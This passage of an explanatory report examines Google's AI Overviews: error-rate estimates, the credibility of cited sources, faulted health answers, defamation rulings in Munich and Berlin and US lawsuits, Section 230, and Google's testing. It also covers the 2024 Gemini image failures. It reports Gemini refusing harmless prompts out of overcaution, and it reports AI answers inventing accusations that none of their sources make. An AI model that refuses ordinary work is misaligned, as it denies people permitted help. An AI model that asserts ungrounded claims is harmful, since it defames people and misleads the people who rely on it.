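That figure may be too low. The trending queries were mostly short, and the study did not weight them by how many people typed them. Older data point to a much higher share. For *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) sent Google the same set of more than 11,000 English queries in 2024 and 2025. In the United States, 67 percent produced an AI Overview in 2025, up from 42 percent a year earlier. But nearly nine in ten of these queries came from three research collections made up largely of questions, which are the searches most likely to trigger an AI Overview. In the study of trending queries, questions produced one at a similar rate, 64.7 percent. The share for all searches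 probably lies somewhere between 13.7 and 67 percent.

The error rate is just as uncertain. All the estimates above apply the 9 percent error rate from SimpleQA's hard questions to everything people look up. The last row of the table uses 3 percent instead, only as an illustration.

| Assumption | Searches with an AI Overview | Wrong answers among them | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every search shows one | 100% | 9% | 51 million |
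| US rate in Aral and colleagues' 2025 data | 67% | 9% | 34 million |
| Rate in Xu and colleagues' 2026 data | 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |
| The same, with easier questions | 13.7% | 3% | 2.3 million |

"Millions an hour" is therefore a reasonable description, while "tens of millions" is right only if AI Overviews appear on a large share of searches and are wrong as often as they are on SimpleQA. None of the estimates measures how many people were misled. Some searchers scroll past the AI Overview, some notice the mistake, and some mistakes are as minor as a museum's opening year being off by one.

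### Are the cited websites reliable?

Xu's team and Aral's team reached opposite conclusions about the quality of the sites Google links to. Aral's team compared AI and traditional search results from 243 countries, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. AI search linked to significantly fewer high-credibility sources and significantly more low-credibility ones.

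Xu and colleagues used a different scale, which combines several sets of ratings by experts and the public into a score from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The sites in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, and the other links on the same results page averaged 0.611. They averaged higher than the other links in all 19 categories, though the difference was not statistically significant in three small ones.

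Xu's paper suggests that a finer scale might make the comparison more precise, because the older ratings put quite different outlets in the same class. But this does not explain the disagreement. When the researchers repeated their analysis with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, AI Overviews still came out ahead. They found no significant difference when they used another measure, based on how news sites link to one another.

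What the researchers counted as the first page seems more important. Their software recorded about 32 links per page, and half or nearly half of all such links went to social media, video and forum sites, which pull the average down. People pay most attention to the top of the page, where the picture changes:

| Ordinary links included | AI Overview sources | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link only | 0.740 | 0.777 |
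| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The first three search results led to slightly more credible sites than those in the AI Overview. The advantage of AI Overviews appears only further down the page. If Aral's comparison contained fewer of the social links near the bottom, that could explain some of the conflict between the studies. Timing could also explain some of it, because Aral's data end in November 2025 and Google may have changed how it selects sources before March 2026. The studies also used different queries, and neither can separate these causes.

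Both comparisons also leave out many websites. The credibility scale covered 60 percent of the links in AI Overviews and 49 percent of the ordinary ones. Official sites such as the National Football League's had no score, although they are presumably good sources on their own schedules.

The two teams also disagree about the variety of sources. Aral and colleagues found that AI search favoured the 1,000 most visited websites and linked less to smaller ones. In Xu and colleagues' data, the five most common sites supplied 20 percent of the links in AI Overviews but 47 percent of those on the first page of search results. A large number of social media links on the first page would also help produce that contrast.

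YouTube, which Google owns, was the most cited site in the 2026 study, with 5.5 percent of the links. Wikipedia had 4.4 percent, Facebook 3.7 percent and Reddit 0.9 percent. In Oumi's test, Facebook was the second most common of 5,380 cited sources and Reddit the fourth, according to The Decoder. Google cited Facebook in 5 percent of the right answers and 7 percent of the wrong ones. This small gap is weak evidence that Facebook posts cause errors, because Google may cite them mainly when a question is obscure and better pages are scarce.

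The 29.8 percent of cited domains that did not appear on the first page averaged 0.757 on the credibility scale, slightly higher than the 0.724 average for those that did. Only 3.4 percent of the links to domains outside the first page went to platforms with user-generated content.

### Would better sources fix the problem?

Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the credibility of an answer's sources and the share of its claims that had support. Credibility depends on which pages Google's systems retrieve, while support depends on what Gemini writes from them. The Yo-Yo Ma answer was wrong even though Google had found the best possible website. Replacing Facebook posts with newspaper articles would lead Gemini to copy fewer false claims, but it would not make Gemini less likely to misread its sources or add claims of its own.

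Google may already be stricter where mistakes are more dangerous. Sources supported 94.8 percent of claims about health, the highest share, followed by 93.7 percent for politics and 91.8 percent for science. Shopping was at the lower end, at 85.9 percent after the researchers removed queries about fast-changing information. The health figure comes from at most 74 AI Overviews, so it is much less certain than the one for sports.

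Links can also make people trust an answer more than they should. Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which people trusted AI search results more when the results included references, even wrong or invented ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education. They also cite a Pew Research Center study of American users, who clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits without one. This is a correlation, and people may have had easier questions when a summary appeared, but it suggests that few readers compare an AI Overview with other pages.

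Some AI answers had no links to check. In the 2025 data, AI answers to Covid queries showed references 50 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for other subjects. The share of Covid queries that got an AI answer had risen from 1 to 66 percent in a year. Every AI Overview in the 2026 study had at least one link, but the study used trending queries, which are too different from the Covid queries to show that Google has closed this gap.

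Aral and colleagues recommend that AI companies trace each significant claim to a specific passage that the reader can open with one click. Google already does part of this. Webb found that its links most commonly point to a passage. But in Oumi's test, a third of the claims were not in the passages Google had chosen.

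## Who has been harmed by wrong AI Overviews, and is Google liable?

A wrong AI Overview can harm the person who reads it or the person or company it describes. A patient may follow bad medical advice, and a company may lose customers because an answer called it a fraud. The evidence of such harm is uneven. Experts who criticised dangerous health answers have mostly described what could happen to someone who believed them. In one criminal case, investigators have counted the victims and the money they lost. Several people and companies have sued over false statements about themselves, but most of those cases are at an early stage.

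### Health answers that experts faulted

The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (January 2026) reported that AI Overviews were giving people false and misleading medical information. In a case that experts called "really dangerous", Google advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the standard advice and could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026).

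Pancreatic cancer often causes severe weight loss, and patients need plenty of calories to get through surgery or chemotherapy. The advice to eat less fat sounds sensible because the pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat, but doctors commonly prescribe enzyme capsules so that patients can digest rich food. One possible explanation for the error is that the model mixed up pancreatic cancer with pancreatitis, an inflammation of the same organ. People with pancreatitis often get advice to eat less fat, so the model could have found respectable pages to support its answer.

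Google also gave bogus information about liver function tests, as Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. These blood tests measure enzymes and other substances that can reveal liver damage. The normal range varies between laboratories and patients, and some people with serious liver disease have normal results. Someone who compares their results with a range in an AI Overview could wrongly decide they are healthy and skip a follow-up appointment.

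Another answer listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer, according to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026). The test checks for abnormal cells in the cervix, so a clear result could falsely reassure a woman with symptoms of vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind said some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders offered "very dangerous advice".

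These experts judged the answers but weren't treating people who had followed them. Their criticism is good evidence that the advice was dangerous, but it doesn't show how many patients saw it or acted on it. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these examples either, because journalists and charities chose them for being bad. Linked pages supported most health claims in Xu and colleagues' small sample, but a claim with a source can still be wrong for a particular patient, as the pancreatitis example shows.

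Google replied that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual and that they were about as accurate as featured snippets, the same comparison Reid had made in 2024. It also said that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that its answers linked to reputable sources, according to Search Engine Journal's article about the investigation. A cropped screenshot could hide an important qualification, but Google itself shortens many AI Overviews until the reader expands them, so some readers also see an incomplete version. The mistake about Yo-Yo Ma showed that an answer can link to a reputable source without agreeing with it.

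The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, noticed that the same search gave a different answer, drawn from different sources, each time. This makes disputes about screenshots hard to settle, because a later search may not reproduce the answer complained about. Two patients with the same question may also get different advice.

On 11 January Google removed some of the health summaries by disabling AI Overviews for specific queries, Edwards (2026) reported in *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds "dangerous" flaws*. The removals suggest that Google no longer wanted to defend those answers, despite what it had said about the screenshots. But blocking a query protects only people who type something close to it. In 2024, the glue answer came back when a reporter worded the question differently.

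Google also relies on warnings. It has said that AI Overviews "will inform people when it's important to seek out expert advice". Gregory's follow-up for The Guardian, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that Google was playing these warnings down. Their visibility also matters in court, because Google has cited its disclaimers as a defence against people who say its AI defamed them.

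### Do readers check the links?

A bad source or a misread page does less damage if readers open the links and notice the problem. Toniolo's *Affidarsi ai risultati dell'IA per le ricerche su Google* (2026), an article for the Italian fact-checking site Facta, describes the Pew Research Center's study of 900 American adults, who clicked on ordinary results about half as often when an AI summary appeared. Even without a summary, most visits did not lead to such a click. Many searches, such as one for a film's release date, need no further reading.

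Pew's comparison covers the ordinary search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that studies show people almost never click the links inside the summary. Pew's figures cover searches on all subjects, and someone with a cancer diagnosis may be more careful than someone checking a football score.

A hospital's website and an anonymous post look nearly the same once the model has rewritten them. If few readers open a link, most will never see a page that contradicts the answer.

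Website owners also complain that AI Overviews reduce their traffic. Toniolo cites Authoritas, a British company that sells search-marketing software, which said that a site in first place could lose about 79 percent of its traffic if its link appeared below an AI Overview. In October 2025 the federation of Italian newspaper publishers asked the country's communications regulator to investigate AI Overviews, calling them a "traffic killer". Publishers lose this traffic whether the answers are right or wrong, so the loss isn't evidence of harm from errors.

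### The impostor who had Google's support

In the fraud case reported in September 2026, the FBI alleges that the Oregon man who posed as a San Francisco 49ers player worked with an accomplice and took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women in four states, according to Harrison Dupré, an average of up to $50,000 each. The FBI says the two men met the women through dating apps and persuaded them to put money into investments that did not exist. Some of the women took out loans to pay.

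Some of the victims became suspicious and looked the man up online. According to court papers, search engines and AI "occasionally stated" that he was a 49ers player, because of false claims he had published about himself. Very little else about him was online, so his own claims filled a data void. An ordinary search result would have shown that a claim came from his own account, but an AI Overview presented it as Google's own statement. He then pointed to an AI Overview as support for his story.

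The allegations are unproven, and nobody has worked out how much of the $1.3 million depended on AI Overviews. The court papers blame search engines and AI in general, and some women may have paid without searching. Still, the case exposes a weakness in Google's advice to check what you read, because the victims who searched were already checking, and the false answer was part of what they found.

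### The publishers who sued in Munich

An AI Overview wrongly linked two Munich publishers to fraud, and a German regional court ruled in their favor (LG München I, 2026). One publisher has 12 publishing brands, and the other is its subsidiary and mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the name of the publishers' online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do about it. A search six days later produced similar accusations.

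Both answers cited a law firm's warning about a different company. That company is suspected of illegal practices, according to UTS (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney. The model attached that company's reputation to the publishers, although the warning did not mention them and no linked page connected them with the other business.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The AI Overviews later changed, and some warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company, but Google did not sign a binding promise to stop the false statements.

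Google made a long list of arguments, and the court accepted very few of them.

| Google's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The publishers' request was too vague because it did not specify search terms | The screenshots identified the statements clearly enough |
| Any ban should apply only in Germany | EU rules provide for other member states to recognise the decision |
| The text did not clearly identify either publisher | Both names appeared in the first AI Overview |
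| Google displays other people's information automatically and does not adopt it as its own | The AI Overview was Google's own statement |
| Google is liable only if someone alerts it to an obvious violation, and the complaints had not shown one | Google could have compared the answer with its sources, but did not do so even after the complaints |
| The publishers had not shown that the accusations were false, and customers had posted similar complaints online | A sworn statement denied any link to the other companies, and unknown customers' reviews did not prove the other accusations |
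| Readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly | A person who makes a false statement remains liable even if readers could disprove it |
| The text had already changed, so an injunction was unnecessary | The system might generate the same statements again |

### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

German law distinguishes between someone who causes harm directly and someone who only contributes to it. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that search engines only contribute to harm when they link to unlawful pages. It reasoned that people could not use the web without search engines and that no company could check every page in advance. A search engine therefore has to act only after it learns of an obvious violation. Google relied on this rule and on the EU's Digital Services Act, which limits the liability of companies that store or pass on other people's content.

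The Munich court found that AI Overviews were different. The answer about the publishers had its own wording and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. More importantly, it contained claims found in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the feature, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The court concluded that Google was directly responsible and could not use the protections for search engines or hosting companies.

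The court also rejected the practical reasons for protecting search engines. People can find pages without an AI Overview, so search would still work if Google had to be more careful. Google would not need to investigate the whole web, because it already has the answer and the pages behind it. At the hearing, Google suggested that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the court said Google had offered no evidence for this.

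Oumi and Xu's team used software to compare thousands of AI Overviews with their sources. Such a comparison would probably have caught this error, because no source linked the publishers to the other company. The software also made mistakes, and comparing every answer with its sources before showing it would take Google time and money. The comparison the court asked for is difficult to do perfectly, but much easier than checking the web.

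Google's argument that people know better than to trust AI blindly did not persuade the court either. The court compared an AI Overview to a newspaper's front page, since publishers are liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated it as unreliable and had to check every link. Google's argument is also in obvious tension with its public claims that AI Overviews are "helpful" and "reliable".

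The court was also concerned that the publishers might have no effective remedy against anyone if Google were liable for the accusation only when it was obviously unlawful. The publishers had no claim against the law firm, because it had never accused them of anything.

Google's right to free speech did not change the outcome. The court treated the general accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects more strongly than a factual claim. But this opinion rested on false factual claims, and it came from an algorithm, not from a person who had formed a belief. The court gave less weight to Google's interest in expressing the opinion because it saw the feature mainly as part of Google's business.

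Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, called the falsehood "ordinary enough" and the liability theory unusual. Some headlines made the theory sound broader than it is. The court left open whether Google might have to check a particular statement only after a complaint. It didn't need to decide, because the publishers had complained twice. A future court could accept that AI Overviews are Google's own statements and still give Google a chance to correct them before holding it liable.

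### The remedy and the appeal

The court banned Google from repeating most of the statements. Each breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for members of Google's management. The court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection business, because the claim was not damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. It also refused to ban a statement about improper sales that did not appear in either AI Overview. Google had to pay 80 percent of the court costs.

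The publishers received no damages because they had asked for an interim injunction, a quick order to stop a violation, and did not have to prove that any customer had left. The ruling establishes that the accusations were unlawful and likely to damage the publishers' business, but not that the publishers lost a particular amount of money.

The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, although some news reports, such as Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), gave the date as 12 June. On 11 June a Google spokesperson told The Decoder that the company was reviewing the decision, which was not final. The spokesperson said AI Overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web" and that the overwhelming majority were accurate. Google also said the overviews could miss context, as ordinary search results could, and that people could "dig deeper and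 verify".

By 16 June Google had decided to appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Google said the case was about "specific and narrowly defined errors", not the basic way AI Overviews present the web. But the court's main reasons, that Google's software writes the text and that only Google can control it, apply to every AI Overview, even though the publishers' case began with one unusual mistake.

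### A different result in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court of Berlin II ruled in Google's favour in a case about perfume. AI Overviews had mentioned a company's branded perfumes and listed "scent twins", cheaper products with a similar smell, with links to shops that sold them. The brand's owner argued that Google was using its trademarks to promote imitations.

SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two decisions, explains why the claim failed. Under EU trademark law, Google would have been liable only if it had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The Berlin court thought a reasonably attentive person would recognise the text as search information, not as advertising by Google, which doesn't sell perfume. The AI Overviews largely repeated the ordinary results and linked each statement to its source. The court found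 no sign that Google had steered people towards particular sellers.

The decisions do not directly contradict each other, because a company can be responsible for a false statement without using somebody's trademark to sell its own goods. The perfume texts also stayed close to their sources, while the text about the publishers made a new accusation and told readers how to protect themselves, and this difference mattered to both courts. SKW Schwarz concluded that a provider's risk grows as an AI answer moves further from its sources and starts to evaluate them.

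That would make ungrounded answers a legal problem as well as an accuracy problem. Such answers are common, but very few would lead to a lawsuit, because most unsupported claims are harmless details or are true despite the missing source. However, a false accusation against a named business is much harder for Google to defend if it cannot point to a page that made the accusation.

By October 2026, another German court had apparently ruled as Munich did. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, counted two German courts that treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. The second does not seem to be the Berlin court, which rejected that view in the perfume case.

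### Defamation suits in the United States

American plaintiffs have made similar complaints against both AI Overviews and chatbots, with mixed results.

| Plaintiff | Product | False statement alleged | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota | AI Overviews | The state's attorney general had sued it | July 2025: it asked a federal court to return the case to a state court |
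| A man suing in Illinois | AI Overviews | He was serving a life sentence for multiple murders | November 2025: a motion to dismiss was pending |
| Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist | Bard, Gemini and Gemma | Women had accused him of sexual assault, and he had a criminal record | July 2026: a judge refused to dismiss the case |
| Mark Walters, a radio host | OpenAI's ChatGPT | Someone had accused him of embezzlement | May 2025: OpenAI won |

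Wolf River's complaint resembles the Munich case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that Google's autocomplete suggested searches such as "Wolf River Electric lawsuit", although no such lawsuit existed. For one of these searches, an AI Overview stated that the attorney general's office had sued several solar lending companies, "including Wolf River Electric", over hidden fees and had obtained judgments that returned more than $300,000 to customers. The company was not a party to any such judgment, and it says in its complaint that none of the linked pages contained the accusation.

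The company and four of its officers sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. Lambert wrote in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the company's request to return it to state court was still pending. The dispute over which court should hear the case comes before any decision on whether Google is liable.

A man sued in Illinois over an AI Overview that allegedly described him as a convicted murderer, according to Mealey's *Parties Brief Court On AI Overview Murder Defamation Case Issues* (2025). In January 2026, apparently in the same case, Google told the judge that the disclaimers on AI Overviews ruled out defamation because they kept ordinary users from taking the answers as fact, Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). That claim is stronger than Google's argument in Munich, which was only that readers know they should check. It also seems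 to conflict with the purpose of a search engine, which people mostly use to find facts.

OpenAI's disclaimers helped it against Walters. ChatGPT had told Fred Riehl, a journalist, that Walters was accused of defrauding and embezzling money from a gun rights organisation. The Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader who saw what Riehl saw would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. But the court decided this after both sides had gathered evidence, including expert testimony about the warnings.

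### Starbuck's case against Google

Google tried to use the Walters decision to end Starbuck's case much earlier. Starbuck sued in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says Google's chatbots made between August and October that year. They falsely linked him to sexual assaults, a shooting and the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He had filed a similar case against Meta six months earlier but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal (2026). None of the statements came from AI Overviews, so the case is relevant here mainly because it shows Google's defences.

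Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" and that he could not name anyone they had misled, Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*. His lawyer called this "equal parts rank falsehood and victim blaming". Google's formal motion made three arguments:

- Starbuck had not identified who received the statements or in what circumstances, and warnings about accuracy meant that no reasonable person would have relied on them.
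- He had not shown "actual malice", which a public figure must prove. It means that the people responsible knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.
- He had not described the damage to him in enough detail for the law of Tennessee, where he lives.

On 24 July 2026, Adams (2026), the judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, rejected all three of Google's arguments. At this stage a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about false claims from Google's AI, which was enough to sustain the part of the case about what those people had read. His account of his emotional distress was enough to support damages. Adams would not rely on Google's disclaimers without evidence of what they said and who had seen them.

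Some of Starbuck's other evidence looks weak. He alleges that one of Google's chatbots generated an admission that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people, and a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him. Google pointed out that Starbuck was asking the court to believe the same software he accused of constantly making things up. The objection is good because a language model can invent an exact number or a confession as easily as a criminal record. Adams accepted the allegations only as possible, and Google can challenge them once the two sides exchange evidence.

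Starbuck's complaints to Google may matter more. He first posted about false statements by Bard in December 2023, and a Google employee contacted him that day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. According to his lawsuit, Google's legal department received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters described the same accusations, Google would find it harder to say nobody there knew its AI was producing them. Adams did not have the letters, so their contents are unknown.

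Complaints mattered in Munich too, where the court noted that Google had not checked the answer against its sources even after the publishers wrote to it. In Delaware they matter for a different reason, because Starbuck must eventually prove what individual people at Google knew. Wolf River might have less to prove if its case gets that far, since a company that is not a public figure often needs to show only negligence.

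### Does Section 230 cover text that Google generates?

Google may have another defence in the United States. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service is not treated as "the publisher or speaker" of information from another provider. If someone posts a lie on a forum, the victim can sue the author but usually not the forum. The same rule has protected search engines that show extracts from other people's pages.

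The protection does not cover a company's own content. Under the law, a company counts as a provider of information if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing that information. This is hard to apply to an AI Overview because Google's model writes the sentences but may take the facts from other websites.

Google could argue that an AI Overview is a longer search snippet, because its systems select pages that other people wrote, shorten them and link to them. If Section 230 protects Google when it copies a false sentence from a website, the argument goes, it should also protect Google when its software accurately paraphrases that sentence. On this view, the person to sue is still whoever wrote the page.

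The argument against protection is that a language model does more than select and shorten text. It generates the wording, combines several sources and sometimes adds claims that appear in none of them. A company that builds and runs such a model seems at least partly responsible for creating its output, and the definition requires only partial responsibility.

Google's liability may depend on the kind of error. Its argument is strongest for errors like the glue advice, which a Reddit user had written, and weaker for the Obama answer, whose sources had not made the claim. If Wolf River is right that no linked page contained the accusation against it, Google may have no other provider to point to. A court could protect accurate summaries but not hallucinations. It could also decide that all text from a model is the company's own, as the broader parts of the Munich court's reasoning suggest.

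The Delaware decision leaves the question open. None of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230, and Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. In Bouck, another American case that comes closer to answering the question, the court allowed claims to continue on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools could make it a "creator" of unlawful content, according to Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026). Bouck could affect AI-generated advertising on social media, which is a different product from search. The court ruled before any findings of fact, its decision doesn't bind other courts, and an appeals court might disagree.

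If Section 230 does protect invented claims, Wolf River could face the problem that worried the Munich court, because it could not sue Google for the accusation and the linked websites never made it. If Section 230 does not protect such claims, American plaintiffs will still have to prove defamation. They will need evidence that someone else read the answer, that a reasonable person would have taken it as fact despite the warnings, and that Google was at fault.

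## What testing did Google do before release, and what did it miss?

Google tested AI Overviews before releasing them in May 2024. Liz Reid listed red-teaming, evaluations with samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of search traffic in *AI Overviews*, the Google blog post that defended the feature after the glue and rocks answers. Google's 2025 guide adds raters, side-by-side comparisons and opt-in trials in Labs, the part of Search for experimental features.

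Google developed most of these methods before AI Overviews, to improve a ranked list of links. They show whether a change helps people on average, but they are much less likely to find a rare answer that is badly wrong.

### How Google tests a change to Search

Huffman (2008), who then led search evaluation, explained the purpose of the tests with an invented example in *Search evaluation at Google*. An engineer suggests moving every page whose title starts with the letter T up three places, and brings several queries for which this improves the results. But a representative sample of queries would show that the change makes most results worse. Huffman wrote that this is why Google tried hard not to rely on anecdotes.

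People judge many of these samples. In *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, Sullivan (2020) described a typical task for Google's raters, who then numbered more than 10,000 and followed guidelines over 160 pages long. Google picks a few hundred queries and shows the raters two pages of results for each, one from the current version of Search and one with the proposed change. For "carrot cake recipe", a rater considers whether the instructions are easy to follow and looks up whether the author has cooking credentials.

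Such side-by-side comparisons show which version people prefer and why. They are a weaker test of accuracy, because a rater can prefer the better of two wrong answers. A rater who researched the glue advice as carefully as the carrot cake would have found that it came from a joke on Reddit, but only if the sample included the pizza query.

In live trials, Google usually turns on a new feature for 0.1 percent of people and compares them with a group that doesn't have it, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. It measures what people click on, how many searches they make, how often they give up and how long they take to choose a result. Google can use these measurements to tell whether a feature is slow or people ignore it. But someone who believes a false answer and closes the page produces the same data as someone who got a correct one.

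Volunteers in Labs ask stranger questions because they know they are trying something new. Google says that millions of people tested AI Mode there and that their queries were twice as long as ordinary ones. Volunteers can also send feedback, but they may be more tolerant of mistakes than the general public, and they can report only the mistakes they notice.

Google has published yearly totals for some of its tests:

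| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live traffic experiments | More than 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Improvements or launches | More than 3,600 | 4,781 |

Raters' work roughly doubled in four years, while the number of live experiments stayed about the same. These totals cover all of Search, and Google has not said how many of the tests involved AI Overviews or what score the feature needed to pass.

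The choice of sample can also hide a serious fault. Huffman described a change that made Google treat more words as synonyms. It looked quite positive on an unweighted sample of the affected queries, but when his team gave more weight to queries where the change would affect users most, they found that it went much too far and treated the Chinese words for "small" and "big" as synonyms. A test of AI Overviews could similarly give dangerous advice more weight than a wrong date, but Google has not said whether its tests do this.

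### Why a sample misses rare failures

Huffman wrote that Google received many millions of queries every day that it had never seen before and would never see again. Nobody can test all of these in advance, so Google relies on samples. Suppose a fault affects one query in a million and Google tests 10,000 queries picked at random. The probability that the fault appears at least once is

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01,

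or about 1 percent. The test would miss the fault 99 times out of 100.

At five trillion searches a year, Google handles about 13.7 billion a day. If the same fault affected one in a million searches, it would occur roughly 13,700 times a day. If it affected one in a million AI Overviews instead, and these appeared as often as in Xu and colleagues' data, it would still occur about 1,900 times a day.

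The table gives the probability of seeing a fault at least once, depending on how common it is:

| Queries tested | Fault in 1 of 100 queries | Fault in 1 of 10,000 | Fault in 1 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A sample of 10,000 is large enough to measure average accuracy. If 9 percent of all answers were wrong, the measured error rate would nearly always fall between 8.4 and 9.6 percent. Google could therefore have been right that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets without knowing about the glue answer.

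A live trial is big enough to contain much rarer faults. A trial on 0.1 percent of users would cover about 13.7 million searches a day, assuming they search as often as the average user, and a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 14 times on the first day. Google might still not notice, because nobody reads all the answers and the click data would look normal.

The calculation explains how Google could miss a single odd query, but it is only a partial excuse, because faults usually affect a whole class of queries. The rocks question was rare, but a system that took satire for advice could fail on any subject The Onion had joked about. Testers who suspected this weakness could have typed in the headlines of a hundred satirical articles instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample.

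Red-teaming is meant for such searches. Whether it finds a fault, common or rare, depends on what the testers think to try. Reid called Google's red-teaming of AI Overviews "robust", and the 2025 guide says it included new approaches for problems specific to generative AI. Google has not published the prompts or the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the testers tried satire and missed the problem, found it and considered it minor, or never tested for it.

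### The image generator that rewrote history

Three months before AI Overviews came out, Google had a failure that a very small test could have found. In early February 2024, it had added a feature to the Gemini app, formerly Bard, that made pictures of people using a separate model, Imagen 2.

Within three weeks users were sharing historically false pictures. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) describes pictures of America's Founding Fathers as black men, the Pope as a woman and a Nazi-era German soldier with dark skin. Gemini also often refused to make pictures of white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of anti-white bias.

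Google at first partly defended the feature. In a statement on Wednesday 21 February, quoted in Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race*, the company called Gemini's wide range of people "generally a good thing because people around the world use it". Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people the next day and apologised on Friday, according to AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*.

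In the apology, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, the model had become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

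Google did the tuning to correct for skewed training pictures. Image generators learn from large collections of pictures, many of which contain mostly white people or show most doctors as men, so without a correction, a request for a doctor will usually produce a man. Raghavan argued that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range of people, which is reasonable because the request leaves the choice open.

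One simple way to get that variety is to add words such as "of different ethnicities" to each prompt before the image model receives it. This works for a request for a dog walker, but it makes a picture of a German soldier in 1943 historically inaccurate. Raghavan did not say whether Google had changed the prompts or trained the model to vary its pictures. Either method needs exceptions for historical settings and for requests that specify a group, such as his example of "a white veterinarian with a dog".

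These were ordinary requests. Even if only one in a hundred image requests had a historical setting, a random sample of 300 would probably have included at least one. A list of prompts about popes, Vikings and soldiers would have exposed the problem faster. Testers also had to check the pictures for historical accuracy, because if they scored only for variety, a racially mixed group of Nazi soldiers would have looked like a success.

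SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024) cites Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who said Google had reviewed the feature several times before release but had not tested "all the ways that the feature might deliver unexpected results". No company could test them all, so a fairer criticism is that Google missed ordinary requests in which variety was obviously wrong.

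Some of Gemini's written answers also caused anger. Asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, it answered that this was difficult to decide because both had "had negative consequences". Albergotti (2024) mentions a similar comparison of Elon Musk's influence with Hitler's in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*. Raghavan's explanation covered only the pictures. In its 2025 guide, Google warns of the same fault in AI Mode, which may occasionally treat two very different things as equivalent in an effort to be neutral.

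Albergotti thought the pictures came from technical errors in the controls added to the model, not from anyone's wish to show a female Pope. He also took the episode as a sign of how fast Google was moving. His interpretation fits Raghavan's explanation that the false pictures came from a correction Google had applied too widely.

### What Pichai promised

On 27 February Pichai told employees in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had shown bias. He called this "completely unacceptable" and wrote that "we got it wrong". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, "improved launch processes, robust evals [tests of a model] and red-teaming", and technical recommendations. The memo, which Albergotti published in full, has no dates or details, so nobody outside Google can check how much of the plan the company carried out.

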